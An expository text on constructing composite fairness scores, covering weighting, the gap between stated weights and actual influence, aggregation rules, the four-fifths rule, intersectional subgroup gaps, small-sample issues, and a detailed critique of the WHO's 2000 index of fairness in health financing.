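Rahman and colleagues let opposing groups express their priorities as weights in model training. Their framework has eight fairness measures, based on three choices: whether to compare individuals or groups, whether to treat existing differences in merit as legitimate or as a product of injustice, and whether to look at everyone or only at people who truly have the predicted outcome. All eight are ratios with a target of 1, so they look ready to add together.

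In one case study, a model predicts which patients will need ten or more medical visits in a year. Healthcare providers want similar patients to get similar predictions, and public health officials want equal predictions across groups.

| Weight on individual measure | Weight on group measure | Individual measure | Group measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 84.7% |
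| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 85.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 85.4% |

Across the table, the individual measure falls by 15 points and the group measure rises by 3, so the providers lose much more than the officials gain. Weighting the two measures equally doesn't necessarily put the individual measure halfway between its highest and lowest values. In this table, equal weights move it 40% of the way from highest to lowest, and on the COMPAS data they moved it three-quarters of the way. In some cases, including COMPAS, moving nearly all the weight to the group measure made both measures worse.

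People negotiating over such weights should therefore choose between the results in each row. No provider or official took part in this study. Rahman and colleagues assigned the preferences, which they call hypothetical, from their reading of the literature.

If a council can't agree on weights, it can postpone the choice. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) builds on a method that draws many random sets of weights and records how often each option takes each place. The method also reports the average of the weights that put an option first, so a councillor who wants system A can see what weights would typically support that choice. The extension gives more influence to simulated rankings that represent groups more evenly. Using it to build a fairness score would be circular, because it requires a measure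 of fairness to begin with.

### Stated weight and actual influence

An indicator's weight can also differ from its influence on the results. In *Step 5*, a set of European Commission training slides, Kovacic distinguishes weights that express relative importance from weights that express trade-offs. Most readers assume that weights express importance, but a weighted average uses them as trade-offs.

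*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and office work, with equal weights. Suppose the three are unrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 across staff, against 1 for each of the others. Publications then account for 78% of the variation in the overall score, and teaching and office work for 11% each, so staff would soon learn that only publications mattered. (The paper prints 1.6% for teaching and for office work, but its own general formula gives 11%.)

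Giving all three equal variance only partly solves the problem. If teaching and office work have a correlation of 0.7, the overall score shares 66% of its variation with each of them and only 23% with publications. These percentages add up to more than 100 because they overlap. Teaching now has almost three times the influence of publications, because people who teach well also tend to score well on office work, which raises their overall score further.

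Paruolo and colleagues found similar discrepancies in published indices. In a 2008 university ranking, the teacher-student ratio had a stated weight of 20% but only about 9% of the total influence. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a weight of 11% and income 33%, yet holding enrolment fixed would have reduced the variation in the index by 81%, almost as much as holding income fixed (84%). The weights were "little more than cosmetic" because the indicators were so closely correlated.

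The city's scores are an extreme case. With equal weights on the original figures, the correlation with the overall score across the three systems is 0.99 for correction, 0.18 for consistency and −0.84 for access. The European Commission's guide advises builders to look for indicators that dominate the overall score (correlation above 0.95), barely count (between −0.3 and 0.3) or run against it (below −0.3). The city has one of each, and among its three systems a better access ratio goes with a lower overall score. Three systems are too few to show a general pattern, but they are the ones the council has to choose from.

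*Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for finding how much of an indicator's influence on the composite comes from its correlation with the other indicators. The method first measures how much of the variation in the composite the indicator explains. It then removes the part of the indicator that the others can predict, and measures how much the remainder explains. The difference between the two measurements is the influence due to correlation. If nearly all of an indicator's influence is due to correlation, changing its weight may have very little effect.

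A builder can also start from the influence each indicator is meant to have and calculate the weights that would produce it. Paruolo and colleagues derived a formula for these weights, but found that the intended influence was often unattainable because some weights would have to be negative. Becker and colleagues use a numerical search that also handles nonlinear relationships.

It isn't obvious that a fairness score should give each attribute a fixed share of influence over the ranking. If every system on offer were about 98% consistent, consistency would have almost no influence, and it shouldn't have more, because it would give no reason to prefer one system to another. Increasing its weight until it had a third of the influence would let tiny differences decide the ranking. The weights would also have to change whenever a new supplier entered, as with min-max scaling. A council that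 has agreed on an exchange rate should keep it and publish each attribute's actual influence as a warning to readers.

A negative correlation between access and correction means that the available systems force a trade-off between them, which the council ought to know before it looks at any total. Becker and colleagues regard negative correlations as a sign of a conceptual problem, and cite a sustainability index whose reviewers concluded that its indicators should stay separate. That advice fits indicators that all reflect one underlying thing, but the attributes of fairness do not.

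### Can the conception justify the weights?

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp expect each weight to follow from the conception of fairness. The Sustainable Development Goals index uses equal weights for a reason of this kind. The goals are officially indivisible, so giving some more weight than others would contradict the idea behind them. This is a better reason for equal weights than a lack of alternatives, but it is arguably also a reason not to average the goals at all. If they are indivisible, progress on one shouldn't make up for failure on another, and in an average it does.

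A conception of fairness and some facts can sometimes set the exchange rate between two attributes. Suppose each group has 1,000 eligible households. Under system A, which gives grants to 80% of the better-served group, one point of access ratio represents eight households in the other group. If the office wrongly refuses 100 households a year, one point of correction represents one household. A council that counted all these households equally would have a reason to weight a point of access eight times as heavily as a point of correction. Anyone who disagreed could say whether they disputed the facts or the principle.

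But this calculation is of limited use in setting the weights. Under system C, where the better-served group's rate is 40%, a point of access represents only four households, so the number of households per point isn't the same in every system. A family that the office refused in breach of its own rules may also have a stronger complaint than one that had a lower chance of a grant. How much stronger isn't specified in the council's text, and weights of 0.6 and 0.2 can't be derived from the phrases "equal chance" and "promptly reverses". For this reason the OECD says that weights are essentially value judgements, whichever method produces them.

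A conception of fairness can rule out some weights. The council's text contains three requirements, so giving any of them a weight of zero, or one so small that the attribute never mattered, would contradict it. The text may also support an order of priority. If the council acted mainly because one group had been getting too few grants, access should count for at least as much as either of the other attributes. That leaves a range of acceptable weights, and the city can check whether its ranking holds throughout that range. The council still has to choose weights within the range. It should explain its choice as exchange rates, such as "one point of consistency makes up for one point of access", because residents can argue with these more easily than with a column of percentages.

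Suppose the council sets goalposts of 0 and 1, so that new suppliers can't change the scores of existing ones, and starts with equal weights for the three attributes. A then scores 0.827 and B scores 0.820. A leads only because the formula lets its good consistency and appeals record make up for giving one group a much smaller chance of a grant.

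## Combining the attributes into one number

A's narrow lead over B depends on using a weighted average (arithmetic mean), which the council's text doesn't require. The table applies five rules to the original figures, with equal weights where a rule uses them. In the formulas, xᵢ is a system's figure on attribute i, wᵢ is that attribute's weight, and the weights add up to 1.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | First |
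|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Σ wᵢxᵢ | 0.827 | 0.820 | 0.767 | A |
| Geometric mean | Π xᵢ^wᵢ | 0.809 | 0.820 | 0.727 | B |
| Minimum | the smallest xᵢ | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.45 | B |
| Floor, then mean | Σ wᵢxᵢ if access is at least 0.8; otherwise the system fails | Fails | 0.820 | 0.767 | B |
| Strict priority for access | compare access; use the next attribute only to break a tie | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.95 | C |

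### How far access can fall

The rules differ in how much they let other attributes compensate for unequal access. Under the arithmetic mean, a system with perfect consistency and correction could have an access ratio as low as 0.46 before it ranked below B, even though one group would then have less than half the other's chance of a grant. The limit is 0.55 under the geometric mean, 0.80 under the minimum or the floor, and 0.82 under strict priority for access. The geometric mean is therefore only slightly stricter than the arithmetic mean in this case.

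The geometric mean penalizes very low figures much more than the arithmetic mean does. The OECD compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first country's geometric mean is only 2.14, while the second's is 6. Raising one of the first country's low scores by a point increases its geometric mean by 19%, while raising one of the second country's scores by a point increases its geometric mean by only 4%. A weak performer therefore has more reason to improve its worst indicator under the geometric mean. The OECD expects countries with some low scores to prefer the arithmetic mean, as A's supplier presumably would.

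The exchange rate between attributes is constant under an arithmetic mean, but under a geometric mean it depends on the system's current scores. With equal weights, making up for a small loss in attribute i takes a gain in attribute j that is xⱼ/xᵢ times as large. For system A, making up for a one-point loss in access takes about 1.6 points of consistency (0.98/0.60). For system C, making up for a one-point loss in correction takes about 2.1 points of access (0.95/0.45).

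Atkinson's formula for the equally distributed equivalent connects three of these rules. If a builder applies it to a system's attributes instead of people's incomes, ε represents how much the council dislikes an uneven record. As ε rises from 0, the score moves from the arithmetic mean through the geometric mean towards the minimum. A ranks above B only while ε is below about 0.39, so even a mild dislike of unevenness is enough to rank B first.

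The geometric mean doesn't work with every scale. On the min-max scale, the worst system on each attribute gets 0, and a single 0 makes the product 0. A is worst on access, B on consistency and C on correction, so all three would score 0.

Using either mean also assumes that the exchange rate between two attributes doesn't depend on a third. The OECD doubts this for environmental indices, because laboratory experiments found that several acidifying pollutants together harm plants more than the sum of their separate effects. Attributes of fairness may interact in a similar way. When an office's decisions are erratic, more households need a working appeal, so a council might reasonably give up more access in exchange for better correction there than in a consistent office, a preference that neither mean can represent.

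### Rules that limit compensation

Under the minimum, a system's score is the score of its worst attribute, so weights and improvements to other attributes have no effect. If C's supplier raised its access ratio from 0.95 to 1, the score would stay at 0.45. An access ratio of 0.80 also counts the same as reversing 80% of wrongful refusals, and that equivalence depends entirely on the scales. If the bottom goalpost for access were 0.5, B's access score would become 0.64, and access would replace correction as B's worst attribute.

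A floor lets attributes compensate for each other only above a set level. It also lets the city reject every system on offer, whereas a mean always produces a winner. A second floor of 0.5 on correction would exclude C and leave only B. But a tiny difference can decide whether a system passes. If the better-served group's grant rate is 80%, a system with an access ratio of 0.79 fails and one with 0.80 passes, though the first makes only eight fewer grants per 1,000 eligible households in the worse-served group. A supplier also gains more from moving just past the floor than from any later improvement of the same size.

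Strict priority has an even sharper edge. An access ratio of 0.951 beats one of 0.950 no matter how badly the first system treats people on appeal. The council could treat small differences as ties, but the ranking can then go round in a circle. Suppose differences in access of up to 0.15 count as ties, which correction then breaks:

| System | Access | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70 | 0.90 |
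| Y | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Z | 0.90 | 0.70 |

X beats Y on correction and Y beats Z on correction, but Z beats X on access, so the ranking is circular. Sorting access ratios into fixed bands prevents this, but a small difference in access can then change the ranking if it crosses the edge of a band, as it can at a floor.

The OECD recommends what it calls non-compensatory methods when several goals are equally legitimate. In the basic form, the builder compares systems two at a time and adds up the weights of the attributes on which each is ahead. The weights then express importance, as most readers expect. With equal weights, A beats both B and C by two attributes to one, and C beats B, so A wins even though it has the widest gap between groups. "Non-compensatory" here means that a large lead counts no more than a small one, so a system can still win with a very bad result on one attribute.

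### Matching the rule to the conception

The builder should choose the rule by asking how the attributes relate to one another under the conception of fairness.

| How the attributes relate | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A gain on one replaces an equal loss on another | Accuracy and correction, within limits | Arithmetic mean |
| They can replace each other, but low levels are harder to make up | An office that needs some of everything | Geometric mean |
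| Either one is enough | A written appeal or a hearing in person | Maximum |
| Each is necessary, and the worst sets the limit | An impartial judge and a chance to speak | Minimum |
| Each is necessary up to some level | Correction, if a little of it is indispensable | Floor, then mean |
| One always comes first | Rawls's basic liberties before economic advantages | Strict priority |

The minimum and the maximum are graded versions of the logical AND and OR. A tree can use different rules in different branches. For the home-care service, the auditor could average the scores for further care and waiting times, then take the lower of that average and the minimum-care score. If minimum care scored 0.60 and the other two 0.90 each, the service would score 0.60, compared with 0.80 under a plain average of all three.

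The arithmetic mean fits the "and" in the council's text badly, because a system could fail one requirement completely and still score 0.67. The minimum fits it literally, but wouldn't reflect improvements to any attribute except the lowest. A floor followed by a mean is probably closest to what the councillors want, since it lets them reject a wide gap in access and still weigh smaller gaps against the other attributes. If they set a floor of 0.8 on access, B wins with 0.820, and the council has to explain why it chose 0.8.

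### The four-fifths rule

The figure is familiar from American employment law. According to Thomas (2009), in *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule*, California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled a panel of 32 professionals, who framed the 80% rule in 1971, and the commission published its guidelines in October 1972. Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted a common set of guidelines in 1978. Two different sets existed at the time, according to the notice for the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*.

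The four-fifths rule compares each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024). The employer must then show that its selection procedure is a valid way to choose people for the job, so a low ratio doesn't settle the matter by itself.

A difference small enough to pass the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers. If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.6, but chance could easily produce that difference. When numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at results over a longer period or from the same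 procedure elsewhere.

The guidelines also allow one part of a selection process to compensate for another. If the whole process shows no adverse impact, the agencies usually won't examine its parts, so an interview that favours a group can offset a test that disadvantages it. However, in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a good overall result is no defence against claims by people whom one discriminatory part excluded. Promoting other members of the same group doesn't help an applicant who failed an unfair test.

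The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) set out the Justice Department's view that the guidelines are unconstitutional, but acknowledged that they were still in effect. Title VII is the federal law against discrimination at work, and disparate-impact liability covers practices that look neutral but exclude more of one group. The office argues that employers who fear such liability will choose people by race to improve their figures. It cites New Haven's fire department, which threw out a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it.

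The Supreme Court had already ruled against New Haven in that case, because the department lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. So the law did restrain the behaviour that worries the Justice Department, though the Office of Legal Counsel replies that the episode shows how strong the pressure is. A minimum fairness score creates the same pressure. The city should require suppliers to show how they reached 0.8, because finding and removing an unjustified rule is different from adding points for race.

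OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, has since removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC had not yet issued a final rule but planned to finish in November 2026, with the change taking effect in January 2027. The change would not bind other agencies, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out to employers that it would not abolish disparate-impact liability.

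Software developers often overstate what the ratio shows. Raghavan and Kim (2026) observe in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* that many efforts to build fair models refer to it as a measure of compliance with anti-discrimination law. Watkins and Chen (2024) trace its spread through fairness toolkits, where its meaning conflicts with the legal one. The city's floor is even further from the original guidelines, because it applies to housing rather than jobs and compares only eligible applicants rather than all applicants. The council can choose 0.8, but it has to defend the number as its own judgement about how large a gap is tolerable.

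### One figure for many subgroups

The access ratio compares two groups, but an auditor who divides applicants by two sexes, five races and four age bands has 40 subgroups and 780 pairs to compare. The auditor has to combine the gaps between them into one number before access can enter the score. In their 2025 workshop paper *Intersectional Fairness Score*, Monnier and George show that this step can reverse a ranking even when everyone agrees on the underlying rates.

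The auditor first chooses whether to compare every pair of subgroups, compare each subgroup with the average, or skip these separate comparisons and measure how strongly the outcome depends on the protected characteristics overall.

The auditor then combines the gaps. A norm adds them up after raising each to a power q:

L_q = (Σ |gapᵢ|^q)^(1/q)

With q = 1, every point of every gap counts equally. With q = 2, larger gaps count for more, and India's Fairness Score uses a version of this in its root-mean-square formula. As q becomes very large, only the largest gap matters. An ordered weighted average sorts the gaps by size and gives each position its own weight, so the auditor can emphasise the largest gaps without ignoring the rest. A threshold count gives the share of gaps above some limit, no matter how far they exceed it.

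Suppose system E gives grants to 60%, 60%, 60% and 20% of eligible households in four subgroups, while system F gives them to 66%, 66%, 34% and 34%. Both average 50%. The table uses each subgroup's distance from that average.

| Rule | E | F | Fairer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm, q = 1 | 60 | 64 | E |
| Norm, q = 2 | 34.6 | 32 | F |
| Largest gap | 30 | 16 | F |
| Share of gaps above 15 points | 25% | 100% | E |
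| Share of gaps above 20 points | 25% | 0% | F |

E isolates one subgroup, while F splits the population into two blocks. Comparing pairs of subgroups instead of distances from the average can change the result again. Half of E's pairs differ by more than 20 points, compared with two-thirds of F's, so E becomes the fairer system by this measure.

To find out how often such reversals happen, Monnier and George generated 1,000 random sets of benefits for four subgroups, all with an average of 50. They ranked the sets for fairness by the sum of distances from the average, and again by the largest gap between any two subgroups. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings. If there are no ties, the two rules put one in eight pairs of sets in opposite orders.

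The two rules disagree a lot, yet auditors rarely explain why they chose one over the other. But the test used random distributions, which real systems don't produce. The rules also differ in both what they compare and how they combine it, so the test can't show which difference matters more. And because the test holds the average at 50, it leaves out levelling down.

Monnier and George suggest norms or ordered weighted averages when the size of the gaps matters most, and threshold counts when their frequency matters more. They call these guidelines preliminary. They also warn that training a model on such a score will push the model towards whichever pattern scores best. Training on the largest gap, for example, would tend to move a model from E towards F, which could put more people in a disadvantaged subgroup.

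### Small groups

The fourth subgroup in system E gets grants at a third of the rate of the others. An auditor who weights gaps by group size may barely notice this if the subgroup is small. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, criticise a rule of this kind from Kearns and colleagues, which accepts a system when, for every group,

(group's share of the population) × |group's result − overall result| < ε

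Here ε is the tolerance. A group one-tenth the size can have a gap ten times larger and still pass. With a tolerance of 0.01, no group below 1% of the population has any protection. If 80 of 10,000 eligible households belonged to one minority and the office refused all of them while giving grants to half of everyone else, the result would be about 0.004, and the system would pass.

The relevant principle, which Himmelreich and colleagues call minimal justice, is that the standard of fairness should not be lower for some groups, especially disadvantaged ones. They make a related objection to a rule from Molina and Loiseau, which limits the expected number of people who face serious discrimination. If the limit is 1% of 10,000 applicants, just under 100 people could face discrimination, however severe. A rule meant to measure equality is inconsistent if it exempts a few people.

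Weighting by size can also discourage data collection. Suppose a model is right for 15% of a minority and 85% of people overall. If the minority makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.007, which passes at a tolerance of 0.01. If the developer collects more records and the minority's share rises to 20%, the weighted gap becomes 0.14 (the paper prints 0.014) and the same model fails. When Himmelreich and colleagues added data on small groups in real datasets, the measured unfairness usually rose.

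Kearns and colleagues used this weighting because estimates for very small groups are unreliable. Suppose every subgroup truly has a 50% chance of a grant, and an auditor sees ten households from each. About 5% of subgroups will have a sample grant rate of 20% or less by chance. Among 100 such subgroups, at least one almost certainly will, so a score based on the largest gap would make a fair system look unfair. The number of subgroups also grows quickly as characteristics are combined. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 from a modest list that leaves out age.

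Monnier and George mention weighting groups by size to limit flukes in small groups, and weighting them by the inverse of size to draw attention to groups that auditors overlook. Inverse weighting makes the statistical problem worse, because the least reliable figures then count the most.

Himmelreich and colleagues propose keeping one standard for every group and reporting the uncertainty separately. For a group of n people with a measured rate m, the plausible range is roughly

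m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

If a group's measured grant rate is 60%, its true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 76% in a group of 25, but only from 57% to 63% in a group of 1,000. If the required rate is 50%, the "optimist" test accepts both groups, because neither group's rate is clearly below 50%. The "pessimist" test accepts only the larger group, because the smaller group's true rate might be below 50%. Both tests check whether every group gets enough, which is a different conception of fairness from equality.

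The optimistic test may miss serious discrimination against a group too small to provide evidence, and an office could exploit this by not gathering evidence. In trials on 18 datasets, however, the optimistic score tended to rise as the model got more data on the group that was lowering it. The pessimistic test would reject almost any system once the subgroups became small enough. The formula also fails for tiny groups. For one subgroup with a single member, it gave a lower limit of −0.11, although accuracy can't be negative.

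The objection to size weighting and the statistical reply are compatible. A group's size should affect how confident the auditor is, but it is no reason to tolerate worse treatment. For its smaller subgroups, the city could combine several years of decisions, much as the American hiring guidelines suggest. If that still leaves only a handful of households, a reviewer can read every file, which would take a few days for 80 refusals.

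## The World Health Organization's fairness index of 2000

In *The World Health Report 2000*, published on 14 June 2000, the World Health Organization (WHO) scored its 191 member states on how fairly households paid for health care. Colombia came first with 0.992 and Sierra Leone last with 0.468. Canada tied for 17th and the United States for 54th. WHO also combined these scores with four other measures to rank whole health systems. It promised new tables every year, but it has never repeated the ranking.

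### Three concerns and one definition

Murray, Knaul and colleagues (2000), in *Defining and Measuring Fairness in Financial Contribution to the Health System*, named three concerns behind the index. Households should not face catastrophic payments. Households in the same position should pay the same (horizontal equity). Payments should also be progressive "to some extent", meaning that richer households pay a larger share of their income. Murray and colleagues deliberately did not assess how far health payments redistribute income, because they took a society's existing redistribution as their starting point. They also chose to keep paying for care separate from using it.

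To measure fairness, WHO divided each household's health payments by its income above subsistence. The payments include out-of-pocket fees, insurance premiums, social security contributions and the part of every tax that the government spends on health. Income above subsistence is roughly what a household spends on everything except food. *How Well do Health Systems Perform?*, the report's second chapter, defines financing as perfectly fair if this ratio is the same for every household, whatever its income, health or use of care.

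Equal shares under this definition are mildly progressive, because poor households spend a larger share of their money on food. Suppose a poor household spends $1,000 a year, $600 of it on food, and a rich one spends $10,000, $2,000 of it on food. If each pays 10% of what remains for health care, the poor household pays $40, or 4% of its total spending, and the rich one pays $800, or 8%.

Equal shares also satisfy horizontal equity, and they prevent catastrophic payments as long as the common share is low. (If every household paid 60%, the country would still get a perfect score.) But no real country has exactly equal shares, and the three concerns imply different penalties for unequal ones. A country should lose many marks for catastrophic payments, some for a regressive system (in which the poor pay a larger share), and perhaps none for a slightly progressive one.

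### Why the formula has a cube

WHO calls a household's share its health financing contribution, or HFC. For n households, the index is

fairness = 1 − 4 × Σᵢ |HFCᵢ − mean HFC|³ / (0.125n)

The analyst cubes the absolute difference between each household's share and the average share. The average of these cubes is at most 0.125, reached when half of households pay nothing and the other half pay everything they have above subsistence. Dividing by 0.125 gives a number from 0 to 1. WHO multiplied this by 4 to spread the scores out, and chose the scale so that a score of 0 would mean more inequality than in any country it had assessed.

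Cubing makes large gaps count far more than small ones. One household 50 percentage points from the average counts as much as 1,000 households 5 points from it. The average share is usually low, so a gap that large nearly always means the household is paying too much. The table compares two invented countries.

| What households pay | Average gap from the mean | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Half pay 5%, half pay 15% | 5 points | 0.996 |
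| 98% pay 10%, 2% pay 60% | 2 points | 0.925 |

Payments in the second country are closer together on average, but it scores much lower because one household in 50 spends more than half of its income above subsistence on health. The cube therefore reflects the concern about catastrophic payments fairly well. WHO found 12 countries, including Brazil, Mexico and Russia, in which more than 1% of households spent at least half of their income above subsistence on health.

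The index would do so better with a different measure of income. It counts a family's non-food spending as its income above subsistence. Suppose a family normally spends $1,000 a year on things other than food, and sells its livestock to pay for a $1,000 operation. Its non-food spending rises to $2,000, so the operation appears to take half of its income above subsistence instead of all of it. WHO acknowledged the problem and reported that subtracting out-of-pocket health payments from income would make most countries look less fair.

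### The same score for opposite systems

Now suppose that half of a country's households are poor and half are rich, and that the average share is 10%.

| System | Poor households pay | Rich households pay | WHO index | Rich average minus poor average | Gap within each income group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 5% | 15% | 0.996 | +10 points | 0 |
| Regressive | 15% | 5% | 0.996 | −10 points | 0 |
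| Arbitrary | Half pay 5%, half 15% | Half pay 5%, half 15% | 0.996 | 0 | 10 points |

In every row, each household is 5 points from the average. The cube of 0.05 is 0.000125, dividing by 0.125 gives 0.001, and multiplying by 4 gives 0.004. All three systems would therefore have ranked above Colombia, including the one where the poor pay three times the share that the rich pay.

Wagstaff (2001), in *Measuring equity in health care financing*, showed that this is a general fault. The index can't distinguish progressive from regressive financing, or either of them from horizontal inequity. A government needs to know which it has, because it might correct regressive financing by changing its taxes but horizontal inequity by insuring people against large bills. Wagstaff instead recommended a method from research on income redistribution, and demonstrated it on out-of-pocket payments in Vietnam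 in 1993 and 1998. Even the two simple figures in the last columns of the table can distinguish these three systems.

The city's access ratio also doesn't show the direction of a gap, since it would be 0.60 whichever group had the lower grant rate. That does less harm, because under the council's conception of fairness a gap in either direction is unfair. Direction mattered to WHO's conception, because WHO had said that it wanted some progressivity.

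WHO's explanation was inconsistent on this point. It called regressive payments unfair and said that taxes and insurance premiums for health should be "progressive or at least neutral". It then said that a system is also unfair if the rich pay a larger share than the poor because, it argued, rich households already subsidise poor ones when both pay the same fraction. This view is coherent for someone who thinks general taxation, not health finance, should do the rest of the redistribution, but it doesn't justify treating a burden on the poor as no worse than an equal burden on the rich.

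WHO admitted that the index "does not distinguish poor from rich households", and printed charts for eight countries to show who paid what. According to its analysis, out-of-pocket payments took a larger share from richer households in India and from poorer ones in Pakistan. The scores alone, 0.962 for India and 0.949 for Pakistan, do not show this difference.

Almeida, Mendes Ribeiro and colleagues (2001) objected to the definition itself in *The Lancet*. They imagined two households with $500 and $100,000 a year left after buying food. If each spends 10% of that on health care, the arrangement is perfectly fair by WHO's definition. But the first household must give up another necessity to pay its $50, while the second gives up luxuries or savings. Food spending is a poor measure of subsistence costs because families also have to pay for housing, clothing and clean water. WHO could have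 met part of this objection by subtracting those costs too.

Almeida and colleagues also said that, by WHO's reasoning, Britain was unfair to its richer households because it funded health care through progressive taxation. That follows from WHO's definition, but the formula penalises moderate progressivity very little. Britain scored 0.977, and Colombia came first even though WHO considered its taxes and insurance contributions for health clearly progressive. The problem is that the formula penalises moderately regressive systems just as little.

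### Families who go without care

A household that can't afford treatment may go without it, and its health payments then look modest. In the invented country where 2% of households pay 60% and the rest pay 10%, the score is 0.925. If half of the households with large bills went without treatment and paid only 10% in taxes, the score would rise to 0.961. If all of them did, it would be a perfect 1.

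WHO acknowledged this and said that its figures almost certainly made countries look fairer than they were. This bias may have raised the scores of some countries where people paid for most care themselves. India, where out-of-pocket payments made up 85% of health spending, ranked just above Italy. WHO attributed the good scores of India and Bangladesh to these payments being fairly progressive and to few families having very large bills, but it could not tell from its data how many families had avoided such bills by staying away from doctors.

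WHO defended the index by saying that it covered only how people share the cost of a health system, and that unfair use of care would appear in its measure of health inequality. Almeida and colleagues replied that health depends on much besides medical care, so inequality in health is a poor guide to who received treatment. They also pointed out that WHO's health measure compared individuals without comparing rich and poor.

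The replies are persuasive. It is reasonable to measure payment and use of care separately, but both must then be measured, and none of WHO's five measures recorded whether people got the care they needed. If each of the two households in Almeida's example bought its own care, one would get $50 worth and the other $10,000 worth, and the index would still be 1.

### Scores for countries without data

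Calculating the index properly requires a household survey, tax records and national health accounts. Almeida and colleagues found that WHO lacked the necessary data for 170 of the 191 countries and estimated their scores from other information about them. WHO also lacked data on health inequality for 133 countries and on responsiveness for 161. Responsiveness is WHO's term for how well a health system meets people's expectations about matters such as dignity and prompt attention.

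Nine of the 16 researchers worked at Brazil's Oswaldo Cruz Foundation, and Brazil had ranked 189th on fairness. They may have had an interest in discrediting the index, but the data were in fact missing.

McKee (2001) set out the criticisms and WHO's replies in *The World Health Report 2000: advancing the debate*, for a WHO consultation in Copenhagen. WHO's researchers said that international statistics on national income and population also rely on estimates, and that they had at least printed their own estimates in italics. They did use italics in the fairness table, but not in the table of overall scores. Their comparison with income and population statistics is weaker. Almeida and colleagues had already answered that those estimates draw on regular observations and on methods other researchers have tested, whereas WHO's methods were new and mostly described in its own unreviewed papers.

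WHO also published a range of plausible values for each score. Sierra Leone's ran from 0.000 to 0.853. The United States scored 0.954, with a range from 0.929 to 0.974. A score of 0.929 put a country in joint 101st place, and a score of 0.974 put it in joint 17th. WHO deserves credit for publishing the ranges, but they were so wide that a country's position meant little.

The scores were also crowded together. Denmark and Djibouti, for example, both scored 0.979. Almeida and colleagues counted 147 countries with scores of 0.9 or more, and took this as a sign that the index discriminated poorly between countries. The formula makes such crowding likely. A country in which half of households paid nothing and the other half paid 29% would still score about 0.90.

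Some results were hard to believe. McKee cites a critic who doubted that Colombia's financing was fairer than Canada's. WHO's researchers defended surprising rankings by saying that the rankings reflected what each country achieved with its resources. That may explain positions in the overall performance ranking, but not in the fairness index, which made no adjustment for resources.

### A quarter of a larger score

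WHO included fairness of contribution in a composite score for each health system, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Average level of health | 25% |
| Equality of health | 25% |
| Average responsiveness | 12.5% |
| Equality of responsiveness | 12.5% |
| Fairness of financial contribution | 25% |

The weights came from an internet survey of 1,006 people in 125 countries, half of whom worked for WHO. The report's annex describes the respondents as public health practitioners. WHO said that men and women, people from rich and poor countries, and its own staff and outsiders all gave nearly identical answers. This agreement makes it less likely that WHO's staff skewed the result, but people who work in public health may share priorities that patients and taxpayers don't.

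WHO then rounded the survey's weights to the nearest eighth. One of Almeida's co-authors recalculated the composite with the unrounded weights, and half the countries moved up or down by up to five places. WHO, which had claimed that the ranking was not sensitive to the weights, replied that few countries moved more than one or two places and that this was within the uncertainty it had published. Both findings can be true. A five-place move matters little to a country in the middle of a list of 191, but the leading countries were very close together, with Switzerland in second place on 92.2 points and Italy in 11th on 91.4.

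The fairness scores were bunched together, which matters more than the rounding. The 147 countries with scores of 0.9 or more were at most 0.092 apart, which at a weight of 25% is only 2.3 points out of 100. Fairness of contribution therefore had much less influence on the order of most countries than its weight suggested. It mattered a great deal for the few countries with very low scores, such as Brazil, whose 0.623 put it about nine points behind Colombia on the composite.

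WHO produced a second overall ranking, of "performance", which compared each country's composite score with what it could have achieved given its health spending and its population's education. The United States came 15th on the composite but 37th on performance. To calculate performance, WHO had to estimate the score of a country with no health system. It gave such a country full marks for fair financing and for equality of responsiveness, a total of 37.5 points. The formula for fair financing also gives full marks in this case, because if nobody pays anything, everyone pays an equal share.

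### What happened to the index

Governments complained, and in January 2001 WHO's Executive Board agreed that the method needed technical consultation. By September, five of WHO's six regions had held meetings and the sixth was about to hold its own. In a paper for that meeting, McKee asked whether fair financing should require redistribution. WHO would have done better to settle this question about the conception of fairness before publishing a ranking.

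Although some wanted WHO to abandon the measure, *Review of World Health report 2000*, written for Britain's aid department, suggested that fairness of contribution could be useful as a separate indicator. WHO's researchers also kept working on the measure, and Murray, Xu and colleagues (2003) published *Assessing the distribution of household financial contributions to the health system* in a WHO book. The title no longer used the word "fairness" and described what the researchers measured without judging it.

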